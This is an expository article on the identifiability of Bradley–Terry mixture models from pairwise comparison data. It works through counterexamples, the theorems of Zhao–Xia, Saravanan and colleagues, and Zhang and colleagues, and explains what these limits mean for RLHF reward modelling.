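# Identifiability of mixtures of Bradley–Terry models from pairwise comparison data

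## Bradley–Terry mixtures and what it means to identify one

A Bradley–Terry mixture is a statistical model of pairwise comparisons made by people with different preferences. It divides the population into types, gives each type its own scores for the items, and treats each comparison as a noisy choice by someone whose type was not recorded. The identifiability problem is whether the comparisons alone determine the types, their scores and their shares of the population. It arises when researchers look for voting blocs in ranked ballots and when developers train language models on the judgments of many annotators.

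Suppose a developer shows annotators a short and a long answer to the same question. Half of the annotators prefer short answers and pick the short one nine times in ten, while the other half prefer long answers and pick the long one equally often. When the developer pools the comparisons, the two answers tie. They would also tie if all the annotators found the answers equally good and chose at random, or if the annotators would rather not choose but the interface had only two buttons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers this last possibility alongside the other two. The developer might want to personalise in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and let people abstain in the third, but can't tell from the pooled count which case applies.

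Such counts matter for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a pipeline in which annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A single reward function has to represent everyone's preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) states the assumption behind this step, which is that aggregating the judgements of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. In the short-and-long case, however, there are two signals, which cancel when aggregated.

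### The model

Write r(i) for the reward of response i. The Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, so the odds that i beats j are e raised to the gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) gives 0.75, and a gap of 2.20 (the natural logarithm of 9) gives 0.9.

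A mixture has K types. Type k makes up a share wₖ of the population, its mixing weight, and has its own reward function rₖ. Chance decides which type of annotator turns up for a comparison, so the share of all comparisons of i and j that i wins, the win rate, is a weighted average:

p(i, j) = w₁ σ(r₁(i) − r₁(j)) + … + w_K σ(r_K(i) − r_K(j)).

The averaging comes after the logistic function, and this matters because the logistic curve bends. Take two equally common types with reward gaps of 4 and −1. The average gap is 1.5, which on its own would give a win probability of 0.82, but the actual win rate is the average of 0.98 and 0.27, or 0.63. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of them. (The mixture has relatives. The Plackett–Luce model extends it from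 pairs to rankings, and random-coefficient models replace the finite list of types with tastes that vary continuously.)

Two ambiguities in the mixture are harmless. Comparisons depend only on the differences between rewards, so they can't determine a constant added to every reward of one type. The usual remedy is to set one response's reward to zero, or to make the rewards sum to zero, separately for each type. The constant doesn't matter for RLHF, because the language model only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. The names of the types are also arbitrary. Swapping the names "1" and "2" between the short-answer type and the long-answer type doesn't change the data. Statisticians call this label switching, and they count two populations as the same if they differ only in the names.

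Noise is a more serious matter. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each annotator a rationality parameter β, with larger values for people whose choices follow their rewards more closely:

P(i beats j) = σ(β · (r(i) − r(j))).

Only the product of β and the reward gap enters the formula. An annotator with β = 2 and a gap of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with β = 1 and a gap of 2. A careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can therefore have the same choice probabilities, and more comparisons from either will not distinguish them. By convention, the mixture formula above in effect sets β to 1 for every type, so differences in noise appear as differences in the scale of the rewards. Two groups that rank everything alike but differ in attention become two types, and saying "the second type cares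 more" means only that its answers are more consistent.

### Three responses, two types

An example with three responses (short, medium and long) shows how much the win rates leave undetermined. Sixty per cent of annotators give the short response a reward of log 3 (about 1.10) and the other two a reward of 0. The remaining 40% give the long response log 3 and the other two 0. Each type therefore picks its favourite with probability 3/4 when it is in the pair, and chooses between the other two with equal probability.

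| Comparison | Short-lovers (60%) | Long-lovers (40%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short beats medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Medium beats long | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Short beats long | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first win rate, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.65.

Each type has two free reward differences, because one of its three rewards is zero by convention, and the mixing weight is a fifth unknown. Three win rates cannot determine all five unknowns, and it is easy to construct a second population with the same win rates. Suppose the two types are equally common, the short-lovers pick short with probability 0.8 (a reward of 1.39), and the long-lovers pick long with probability 0.7 (a reward of 0.85). Short then beats medium at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, medium beats long at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40, and short beats long at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

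In the first population, the short-lovers are the majority and both camps feel equally strongly. In the second, the camps are the same size, but the short-lovers feel more strongly. The two populations have exactly the same win rates, even though the difference between them would matter a good deal to a politician.

### Three grades of identifiability

The parameter of the model is the complete list of mixing weights and rewards. A model is *strictly identifiable* if no two different parameters give the same distribution of data. For mixtures, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) counts parameters as the same if they differ only in how the types are labeled. For example, if a single type compares two responses and the reward of one is fixed at 0, a win rate of 0.75 for the other means its reward must be the logarithm of 3.

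*Generic identifiability* is weaker because it allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. A parameter drawn at random from a continuous distribution falls in such a set with probability zero. For example, suppose the data determine a and the product ab. Dividing ab by a then gives b unless a = 0, and the line a = 0 has no area in the plane of pairs (a, b).

The *identified set* is the set of all populations that give exactly the same data distribution as the true one. If the data determine only that two non-negative numbers add up to 1, the identified set is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For the three responses above, it includes a family of populations in which each type has one favourite and the share of short-lovers can be anything between 30% and 80%. As their share falls, their preference for the short response must get stronger to keep the win rates fixed, and at 30% they would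 have to pick it every time.

An identified set can still be informative. Saravanan and colleagues work one out for a single pair of responses. They code a win for the first response as +1 and a loss as −1, write μ for the average answer, and measure lasting disagreement by the variance of annotators' individual average answers. If nobody wants to abstain, this variance can be anything from 0 to 1 − μ². With a tie, μ is 0, and anything from no lasting disagreement to a complete split is possible. With a win rate of 0.95, μ is 0.9 and the variance is at most 0.19, so a lopsided result leaves little room for a hidden group that consistently prefers the other response.

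A single non-identifiable parameter value is enough to break strict identifiability, so a model's failure to be strictly identifiable does not show that a particular estimate is ambiguous. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, considered an earlier analysis that had fitted four voting blocs to Irish election data with five alternatives. They proved that a four-type model of that size is not strictly identifiable, and they warned that a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well. The theorem does not establish whether this is true of the Irish estimates.

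### Exact probabilities and finite samples

All of these definitions assume that the analyst knows the win rates exactly, as if from infinitely many comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* and set aside the statistical and computational difficulties. Estimation, which approximates the parameter from a finite sample, is a separate problem.

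Zhao and Xia point out that if a model is not identifiable, no estimator can be consistent. A consistent estimator converges to the true parameters as the data grow, whatever they are. With 10,000 comparisons of short and medium, the developer would know the win rate of 0.65 to within about half a percentage point, and with a million, to within about a twentieth of a point. Neither sample would show whether the population splits 60/40 or 50/50.

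An identifiable parameter can still be nearly impossible to estimate accurately. In the toy example with a and ab, b is identifiable when a = 0.01, but an error of 0.001 in the product becomes an error of 0.1 in b. Identifiability for "all except a set of measure zero" is therefore a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the parameters near that set, where estimation is hard, have positive measure.

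In the example with three responses, if the population had only one type, the odds would multiply, so win rates of 0.65 and 0.40 would imply that short beats long at a rate of 0.553. The true rate is 0.550, so an analyst with exact win rates could rule out a single Bradley–Terry type. With real data, a gap that small would reach two standard errors only at around 300,000 comparisons of each pair. A developer with less data would find that one reward function fits very well and would have no reason to suspect that nobody in the population holds it.

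### One comparison per annotator, or several

How much can be learned from the data also depends on whether the analyst can tell which comparisons came from the same annotator. In *single-comparison data*, the analyst can't link any two comparisons this way, either because each annotator answered only once or because the dataset lacks annotator identifiers. However large such a dataset is, it contains only the win rates and how often each pair was compared. In *grouped data*, the analyst knows which comparisons share an annotator, but not the annotator's type.

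Grouped data carry joint probabilities. For two questions put to the same person, the chance that a beats b and c beats d is

w₁ σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) σ(r₁(c) − r₁(d)) + … + w_K σ(r_K(a) − r_K(b)) σ(r_K(c) − r_K(d)).

Asking every annotator the same question twice shows whether the tie between the short and the long answer comes from coin-tossers or from two opposed camps, which the pooled data cannot show. Coin-tossers contradict themselves half of the time. Annotators from the two camps contradict themselves only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while two annotators picked at random still disagree half of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two disagreement rates, here 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, always equals half the variance that measures lasting disagreement.

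The product in each term of that formula relies on the assumption that an annotator's answers are independent given the annotator's type. This fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which makes their preferences look strong even if the first answer was random. Zhao and Xia raise a related problem. If an annotator's answers all come from a single ranking, then "short over medium" and "medium over long" imply "short over long", whereas independent Bradley–Terry choices can form a cycle. If the types are too coarse, people of the same type still have different preferences, which also makes each person's answers dependent. In each case, the analyst may mistake the extra dependence for additional types or for types with stronger preferences.

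The two forms of data differ so much that a proof for one does not carry over to the other. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier results on mixtures of ranking models relied on several comparisons from one user, or on a full ranking, and so did not cover single comparisons.

### Three targets

"Recovering the preferences" of a mixed population can mean at least three things, and the data may allow one of them and not another.

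The first target is the population itself, the types with their rewards and mixing weights. The definitions of identifiability above concern this target.

The second is the type of a particular annotator, which a developer needs for personalisation. Complete knowledge of the population is not enough to determine it. In the 60/40 population, an annotator who picks short over medium is a short-lover with probability 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%, up from 60% before the answer. One answer is weak evidence, and single-comparison data contains only one from each annotator.

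The third is an aggregate, a single ranking or score for everybody. Some aggregates, such as the win rates and anything computed from them, are available without identifying the mixture. The average reward, which weights each type by its share, cannot be computed from win rates. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural objective for a language model that must serve all types at once, and they prove that without information about annotators no method can learn even the ranking of responses by average reward. Liu and colleagues treat the choice between an average, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility and a robust compromise as one to make before fitting a model.

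In the 60/40 population, the average reward is 0.66 for the short response, 0.44 for the long and 0 for the medium. Now suppose 78% of annotators mildly prefer short, with a reward of 0.81 for it, and 22% strongly prefer long, with a reward of 3.04 for it. The win rates are again 0.65, 0.40 and 0.55, but the average reward is now 0.63 for short and 0.67 for long. To maximise the average reward, a developer should train towards short answers in the first population and long ones in the second, but cannot tell from single comparisons which population the annotators come from.

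## Populations that one comparison per annotator cannot tell apart

Single-comparison data contain only the win rates and how often each pair was compared. The developer normally decides which pairs to show, so the frequencies carry no information about the annotators. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the win rates as the preference information that comparison data encode, whatever process generated the data. With n responses, the n(n − 1)/2 win rates, one for each pair, form the win-rate matrix.

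When each annotator makes one comparison, the distribution of the data depends on the types and their mixing weights only through the matrix of pairwise win rates. Suppose 100 annotators each compare a short answer with a long one, and 58 prefer the short one. If the short answer's win rate is p, that particular sequence of results has probability p⁵⁸(1 − p)⁴², and the types and mixing weights affect this probability only through p. The probability of the whole dataset is a product of such terms, one for each pair. Two populations with the same matrix therefore give every possible dataset the same probability, so the comparisons cannot favour either of them. The problem is then to find which mixtures share a matrix.

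This reduction assumes that an annotator's type does not affect which pairs the annotator sees. Fang and colleagues point out that statistical analyses usually make a similar assumption, but that in real networks the choice of comparisons and their outcomes may be linked. If annotators who prefer long answers skip any prompt where both answers are short, the win rates for those prompts describe only the annotators who answered them.

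### Two camps, or one camp and a crowd

Let r be any reward function over any number of responses. In the first population, 60% of annotators have reward r and 40% have reward −r. In the second, 20% have reward r and the other 80% are indifferent, with a reward of 0 for every response.

Now pick any two responses, and write s for the probability that an annotator with reward r chooses the first. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), an annotator with reward −r chooses it with probability 1 − s. An indifferent annotator chooses it half of the time. The two win rates are

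0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

0.2s + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2s.

If s = 0.9, the first population gives 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 and the second gives 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58. The two expressions are equal for every s, and so for every pair. Collecting more responses therefore cannot tell the populations apart, even though it makes the matrix larger.

It is easier to see why after removing what the populations have in common, which is 20% of annotators with reward r. The remainder of the first population is 40% with r and 40% with −r, and the remainder of the second is 80% who are indifferent. Two opposed camps of equal size cancel on every pair, so they look like a crowd of coin-tossers. More generally, if a share a of the population has reward r, a share b has −r and everyone else is indifferent, the win rate is

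0.5 + (a − b)(s − 0.5).

The formula depends on a and b only through the lead, a − b. A lead of 20 points could mean 60% against 40%, 50% against 30% with 20% indifferent, or 20% against 0% with 80% indifferent. Similarly, in any larger population that includes a pair of opposite types, we can replace equal numbers of annotators from the two camps with indifferent ones until the smaller camp disappears. This leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged and does not increase the number of types.

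Among populations of this form (some share for r, some against, the rest indifferent), the win rates among three responses with different rewards determine both r and the lead, but not how many people are against r. Suppose r gives the short response log 9 (about 2.20), the medium response log 3 (about 1.10) and the long response 0. In both populations, short then beats medium at a rate of 0.55, medium beats long at 0.55, and short beats long at 0.58. A larger lead of 40 points with weaker preferences would match the two rates of 0.55 if each type picked its preferred response in those pairs with probability 0.625, but short would then beat long at about 0.594 instead of 0.58.

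### What a developer would conclude

Practitioners usually fit one reward function to all the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution is from another, and weight each pair by how often annotators compared it. If the three pairs in the example above come up equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.35 for short, 0.17 for medium and 0 for long.

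The fitted model predicts 0.544, 0.544 and 0.586, close to the true rates of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.58. A developer would conclude that annotators slightly prefer short answers, but no annotator in either population has the fitted rewards. The annotators who prefer short answers do so about six times as strongly as the fit suggests, and the others either prefer long answers just as strongly or don't care about length.

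The fitted numbers also depend on which pairs the developer chooses, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. The fitted gap between short and long would be 0.40 if annotators compared only short with medium and medium with long, but 0.32 if nearly all the comparisons were between short and long.

Checking for cycles wouldn't reveal the camps either. Fang and colleagues describe strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that every Bradley–Terry model meets. If i beats j and j beats k, each at least half of the time, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The 60/40 population also meets this condition, because its win rate always rises with the reward gap r(i) − r(k).

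Suppose the developer suspects hidden groups and fits a mixture of two types. Both populations are two-type mixtures with the same likelihood on every dataset, so the choice between them depends on something other than the comparisons, such as the algorithm's starting point or a prior. Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't help, because both populations give identical predictions. If the software returns 20/80 when the truth is 60/40, the developer will think that four annotators in five don't care about length and that nobody is worse off with short answers. In fact, 40% of annotators would pick the long answer over the short one nine times in ten. If the error went the other way, the developer might maintain a long-answer version of the model for a group that doesn't exist.

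The error is harmless if a developer only wants to maximise the average reward. That average is 0.6r − 0.4r = 0.2r in both populations, so the developer can train towards short answers without knowing which population is real. The averages match here because the types are opposite, and they can differ for other pairs of populations with the same matrix. Someone who wants to personalise the model, or to protect the people it serves worst, still needs to know whether the 40% exist.

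### One response that stands out

Opposite types are not the only source of trouble. Zhao and Xia proved a general theorem for data in which annotators rank their top l₁ responses, or rank small subsets of up to l₂ responses. A mixture of K types is not strictly identifiable from such data if

K ≥ (l₁ + l₂ + 1)/2.

Pairwise comparisons have l₁ = 0, because annotators don't rank their overall favourites, and l₂ = 2, because each subset has two members. The right-hand side is then 1.5, so strict identifiability fails for every mixture model with two or more types. The condition doesn't depend on the number of responses, so a developer cannot avoid this result by collecting comparisons of more responses.

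The proof constructs populations in which all responses except one, a, have the same reward within each type. The types then differ only in how much they like a. Every annotator chooses between any two of the other responses with equal probability, and an annotator of a given type picks a with the same probability q against each of them. However many responses there are, the win-rate matrix therefore contains only one number that depends on the population, the average of q.

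We still need two different mixtures with the same average q. Given 2K types with different values of q, we look for a coefficient for each type such that the coefficients sum to zero, the products of coefficient and q also sum to zero, and K of the coefficients are positive and K negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of both equations and dividing by the sum of the positive coefficients then gives two mixtures of K types each, with weights that add up to 1 and the same average q.

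Zhao and colleagues, who used the method earlier for full rankings, point out that the argument proves much less without the requirement about signs. One sign might differ from all the others, and the argument would then match a single type with a mixture of 2K − 1 types, which would show nothing about mixtures of K types.

Zhao and Xia guarantee the right signs with an explicit formula. They describe a type by the strengths of its responses, which are e raised to their rewards, rescaled to sum to 1. Let eᵢ be the strength of response a in type i, and number the types from the smallest strength to the largest. For pairwise comparisons of n responses, the coefficient of type i is

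((n − 2)eᵢ + 1) / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (eᵢ − eⱼ).

The numerator is positive. The denominator has 2K − 1 negative factors for the type with the smallest strength, one fewer for the next type, and so on, so the signs alternate from one type to the next. An algebraic identity makes both sums zero.

With three responses and two types per mixture, the strengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give round numbers:

| Strength of a | Chance that a wins | Coefficient | Population | Share |
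|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | −25 | First | 20% |
| 0.4 | 4/7 | 87.5 | Second | 70% |
| 0.6 | 3/4 | −100 | First | 80% |
| 0.8 | 8/9 | 37.5 | Second | 30% |

In the first population, a beats each of the other two responses at a rate of 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 3/4 = 2/3. In the second, the rate is 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 8/9 = 2/3. The other two responses tie with each other in both populations. A fifth of the first population dislikes a, while everyone in the second leans towards it, and no two of the four types are opposites. The populations still match after adding any number of responses that tie with those two in every type.

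A population with only one type, which assigns a reward of log 2 to a and 0 to everything else, also has the same matrix. So the win rates don't even determine the number of types, and a perfect Bradley–Terry fit is not evidence that annotators agree. A perfect fit can also occur without annotators who have rewards. Pukdee and colleagues show that the win rates have exactly the Bradley–Terry form whenever the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate generators, one for "good" responses and one for "bad".

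The theorem should worry a developer most when a prompt has only two responses. Every population then has the form that the construction needs, because there is only one response besides a. This is the normal case within a single prompt, since Saravanan and colleagues describe a prompt paired with two candidate responses as the standard set-up for preference data. With more responses, the construction needs every type to be exactly indifferent among all the responses except a. Real annotators would rarely satisfy this, and the theorem concerns only strict identifiability.

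### Disagreement without a reward model

The examples so far assume that each type has a reward function. Saravanan and colleagues drop this assumption. For a given pair of responses, each annotator has some probability of preferring the first, of preferring the second, and of having no preference, which could mean a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare. The interface requires a choice, so annotators with no preference toss a fair coin.

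As before, μ is the average answer when a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so the win rate is (1 + μ)/2. Write τ for the variance of annotators' individual averages, the measure of lasting disagreement. The new quantity is α, the share of answers that would have been non-answers if the interface had allowed them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the combinations compatible with a given μ are exactly those with

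0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both upper limits hold because coin tosses average out to zero. An annotator who has no preference half of the time therefore has an average answer between −0.5 and 0.5. Averaging over the whole population gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its absolute value, so the mean of the annotators' squared averages is also at most 1 − α. The variance is that mean minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ².

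Every combination within the limits is possible. Lasting disagreement is zero if all annotators are alike. It reaches its upper limit if a share (1 − α + μ)/2 always prefers the first response, a share (1 − α − μ)/2 always prefers the second, and a share α never has a preference. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

For a win rate of 58%, μ is 0.16, so up to 84% of the answers could be coin tosses by people who would rather not have chosen. If those people are 20% of the population, lasting disagreement τ can be anything from 0 to 0.77. On a pair with s = 0.9, the 60/40 population from the earlier example has τ = 0.61, and the 20/80 population has τ = 0.10. In the 20/80 population, α might be 0 if the indifferent annotators are content to pick at random, or 0.8 if they would have abstained. A Bradley–Terry mixture cannot distinguish between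 being content to pick at random and preferring to abstain.

A win rate of 50% (μ = 0) allows the widest range of values for α and τ. The possible values form a triangle with α + τ ≤ 1, and its corners correspond to the three explanations for the tie between the short and the long answer: changeable preferences that all annotators share (τ = 0, α = 0), two equal groups whose preferences never change (τ = 1, α = 0), and no preferences at all (τ = 0, α = 1).

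The other points in the triangle are mixed cases. For example, if a third of the annotators always prefer short, a third always prefer long and a third would decline to answer, then α = 1/3 and τ = 2/3.

No statistical test can distinguish two such populations better than chance. Suppose a test outputs "two camps" with probability c when there are two camps. It must do so with the same probability when everyone is alike, because the comparisons have the same distribution. Its error rate is therefore 1 − c when there are two camps and c when everyone is alike. These rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however many comparisons are collected. Saravanan and colleagues extend the argument from tests to decisions. If the right action differs between the two populations, the probabilities of acting wrongly in each add up to at least 1. A developer who knows from other sources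 that preferences about length tend to last can still guess that there are two camps, but these comparisons add no evidence for or against that guess.

A simulation also compared three kinds of disagreement that produce the same win rates: one with little lasting disagreement and few non-answers, one with much more lasting disagreement (τ = 0.35), and one with many more non-answers (α = 0.35). A rule given only 512 unlinked comparisons per pair performed near chance at choosing whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask further questions. The simulated annotators come from the constructions in the proof, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence about how often real annotators fall into each group.

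It is generous to assume that annotators with no preference choose as if by a fair coin flip. If they tend to click on the longer answer instead, a 58% win rate for long answers could come from a population in which nobody prefers them, and then even μ is unknown. Saravanan and colleagues adopt the fair coin to make forced choices as informative as possible. They also caution that lasting disagreement may not be about values, since two annotators who read the instructions differently will disagree just as persistently.

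### Which assumption does the work

All of these results rely on answers not being grouped by annotator, but to different degrees. Asking each annotator the same question again would reveal the two camps behind a 50% win rate and separate the 60/40 population from the 20/80 one. With s = 0.9, annotators in the first population would contradict themselves 18% of the time, and those in the second 44%. The two-button interface would still leave people with changeable preferences indistinguishable from people with none, because both groups give a fresh random answer each time.

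The theorem about lasting disagreement and non-answers also depends heavily on the freedom of the latent model. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any permitted values of μ, τ and α for each pair can occur together in a single population. They construct this population by giving each annotator a separate disposition for every pair and drawing these dispositions independently. An annotator's view of short against medium then has no bearing on their view of medium against long, and asking about a thousand more pairs doesn't narrow the possibilities for any pair. A Bradley–Terry type has much less freedom, because if it prefers short to medium and medium to long, it must prefer short to long by the sum of the two gaps. Comparisons of different pairs therefore constrain one another, which gives the analyst some hope of recovering the types from the matrix.

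The hope of identifying the population depends on limiting the number of types in advance. With two types, the opposite-camps population cannot be told apart from a 20/80 one. Allowing a third, indifferent type adds a continuous range of indistinguishable populations between those two. The Bradley–Terry form does not guarantee identifiability by itself, since the 60/40 example satisfies it exactly. Saravanan and colleagues also cite Chidambaram and others, who found binary comparisons insufficient in their own model of annotators with hidden types.

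The 60/40 example depends on the two camps being exact opposites. The second camp must reverse the first camp's reward for every response and be equally consistent. If its rewards were −0.9r, the camps would no longer cancel and the formula 0.4 + 0.2s would fail. The populations would still be hard to tell apart from a finite sample, because a population with almost opposite camps has almost the same matrix as one with a small camp and an indifferent crowd.

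Zhao and Xia's construction similarly depends on exact ties among all the responses but one. With three or more responses, both coincidences occur only on a set of measure zero. The two counterexamples therefore do not settle whether a typical population shares its matrix with another population. According to Fang and colleagues, almost no two-type population does if there are at least five responses and annotators compare every pair.

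## When two types can be recovered from win rates alone

Zhang and colleagues settled a long-open question by proving that win rates alone can identify a mixture of two types. Suppose that the types have unknown rewards and unknown mixing weights, and that annotators compare every pair in a set of at least five responses. The win rates then determine the rewards and the weights, up to swapping the labels of the two types, for every population outside a set of measure zero. No annotator has to make more than one comparison.

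Two-type mixtures are therefore generically identifiable from single-comparison data. Strict identifiability still fails because some populations, such as those with opposite camps, are ambiguous, but these populations have zero volume in the space of all two-type populations.

When the theorem applies, exact win rates also determine everything that depends on the types, such as the average reward. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about annotators. Their result still holds for methods that must work in every population.

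### Counting equations and unknowns

With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, and each one gives an equation. A population of K types has K(n − 1) free rewards, because one reward per type is zero by convention, and K − 1 free mixing weights, because the weights add up to 1. Together these make Kn − 1 unknowns.

| Responses | Win rates | Unknowns with two types | Unknowns with three types |
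|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With four responses and two types, there are six equations for seven unknowns. A smooth map from a seven-dimensional space to a six-dimensional one cannot be one-to-one, so a typical two-type population lies on a curve of populations with the same win rates. Four responses are therefore too few even for generic identifiability. With five responses, there are ten equations for nine unknowns.

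In general, the number of win rates minus the number of unknowns is

n(n − 2K − 1)/2 + 1.

At n = 2K + 1 the first term is zero, so there is one more equation than unknowns. With two or more types and between 2 and 2K responses, the difference is at most 1 − K, which is negative. The equations therefore first outnumber the unknowns at five responses for two types, seven for three types and nine for four types.

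With five responses, the ten pairwise win rates of a two-type population depend on only nine numbers. The win rates that such populations can produce therefore fill at most a nine-dimensional surface in the ten-dimensional space of possible win rates. Most tables of ten win rates fit no two-type population, so exact win rates could refute the assumption that there are only two types.

### Why a sufficient count is not a proof

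A system with as many equations as unknowns can still have more than one solution. The equation x² = 4 has two solutions, and the equations x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 6 have infinitely many because the second repeats the first. Both kinds of ambiguity can happen in models with hidden types.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, describe an example due to the statistician Leo Goodman. People from three hidden classes answer the same four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 parameters (four probabilities for each class and two free class sizes), and the distribution of the answers has 15 free dimensions. The distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 of them, so typical parameter values can't be recovered from the distribution, even though it has more free dimensions than the model has parameters.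 Allman and colleagues add that even when the dimensions match, several separate parameter values can give the same distribution, just as x² = 4 has two solutions.

A population in a Bradley–Terry mixture can be ambiguous even when there are far more equations than unknowns. With 100 responses and two types, there are 4,950 win rates and only 199 unknowns, yet the 60/40 population with opposite camps has the same win rates as the 20/80 one. Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns therefore wasn't enough to show that such cases are exceptional, and Zhang and colleagues had to count the equations' solutions.

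### The proof for five responses

The proof works with strengths, which are e raised to the rewards. Write xᵢ and yᵢ for the strengths of response i in the two types, scaled so that x₁ = y₁ = 1, and w for the share of the first type. The equation for responses i and j is

w · xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ) + (1 − w) · yᵢ/(yᵢ + yⱼ) = p(i, j).

Multiplying by both denominators turns it into a polynomial equation:

w xᵢ(yᵢ + yⱼ) + (1 − w) yᵢ(xᵢ + xⱼ) = p(i, j)(xᵢ + xⱼ)(yᵢ + yⱼ).

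This step can introduce false solutions. If xᵢ and xⱼ are both zero, both sides equal zero whatever the win rate is. Zhang and colleagues exclude these cases by adding equations of the form t(xᵢ + xⱼ) = 1, which have no solution when the sum is zero.

The true population always solves the equations, and so does the same population with the names of the types swapped. These two solutions are distinct unless the types coincide. A proof must show that the equations almost never have a third solution.

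The strategy is to count every solution for one test population and then extend the result to almost all others. It relies on the solutions of polynomial equations moving gradually as the coefficients change. A double solution can split into two, but the count already includes it twice, so the count can rise only if a new solution comes in from infinity.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this danger with the equation (1 − tx)x = 0. At t = 0 its only solution is x = 0. At t = 0.01 it has two solutions, 0 and 100, and the second moves further from 0 as t approaches 0. Someone who counted solutions only at t = 0 would wrongly conclude that the equation usually has one.

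To recognise such bad test points, the proof uses a Gröbner basis, which is an equivalent set of polynomial equations that makes it possible to eliminate the unknowns one after another, much as Gaussian elimination does for linear equations. For example, the equations

x₁x₂ = 2 and t x₁x₂ + x₁ = 1

have the Gröbner basis

x₁ + (2t − 1) = 0 and (2t − 1)x₂ + 2 = 0.

The coefficient 2t − 1 vanishes at t = 1/2, where there is no solution, and x₂ grows without bound as t approaches 1/2. In the proof, a parameter value counts as bad if any coefficient of the Gröbner basis that depends on the parameters vanishes there.

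If a test point is not bad, the number of solutions there is an upper limit for all nearby parameters. Because the equations are polynomial, the same limit holds for all parameters except those at which certain non-zero polynomials vanish. These exceptions have measure zero, since a non-zero polynomial in one parameter, with the others held fixed, has only finitely many roots.

The test population has the following strengths:

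| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type (30%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second type (70%) | 1 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Its ten win rates, to three decimal places, are these (each entry is the rate at which the response in the row beats the response in the column):

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.235 | 0.283 |
| **2** | | 0.449 | 0.609 | 0.646 |
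| **3** | | | 0.654 | 0.685 |
| **4** | | | | 0.553 |

In every pair, the response that the majority prefers wins more than half of the comparisons. The pooled results therefore give the ranking 3, 2, 4, 5, 1, and the table shows no obvious sign of a minority that ranks response 5 first. Zhang and colleagues solved the equations with Magma, a computer algebra system that can calculate with exact fractions, and found exactly two solutions. These must be the true population and the same population with the two types' names swapped.

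So almost every population on five responses has exactly two solutions, the true population and the same population with its two types renamed. The computation also covered complex numbers, so there is no third solution even if the strengths are allowed to be complex.

The proof depends on these computer calculations, but the published code for the Gröbner basis has a minus sign before the last term of each equation, where the text has a plus. The code that counts the solutions has the correct sign. The minus may be only a misprint, but it would be worth rerunning the calculation before building on it.

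### Adding more responses

No further computer calculation is necessary for six or more responses. Suppose the analyst already knows the share w and the strengths aᵢ and bᵢ of five responses in the two types. A sixth response has unknown strengths x and y. If pᵢ is the rate at which response i beats it, the polynomial equation becomes

pᵢ xy + (pᵢ − 1 + w) bᵢ x + (pᵢ − w) aᵢ y = (1 − pᵢ) aᵢbᵢ.

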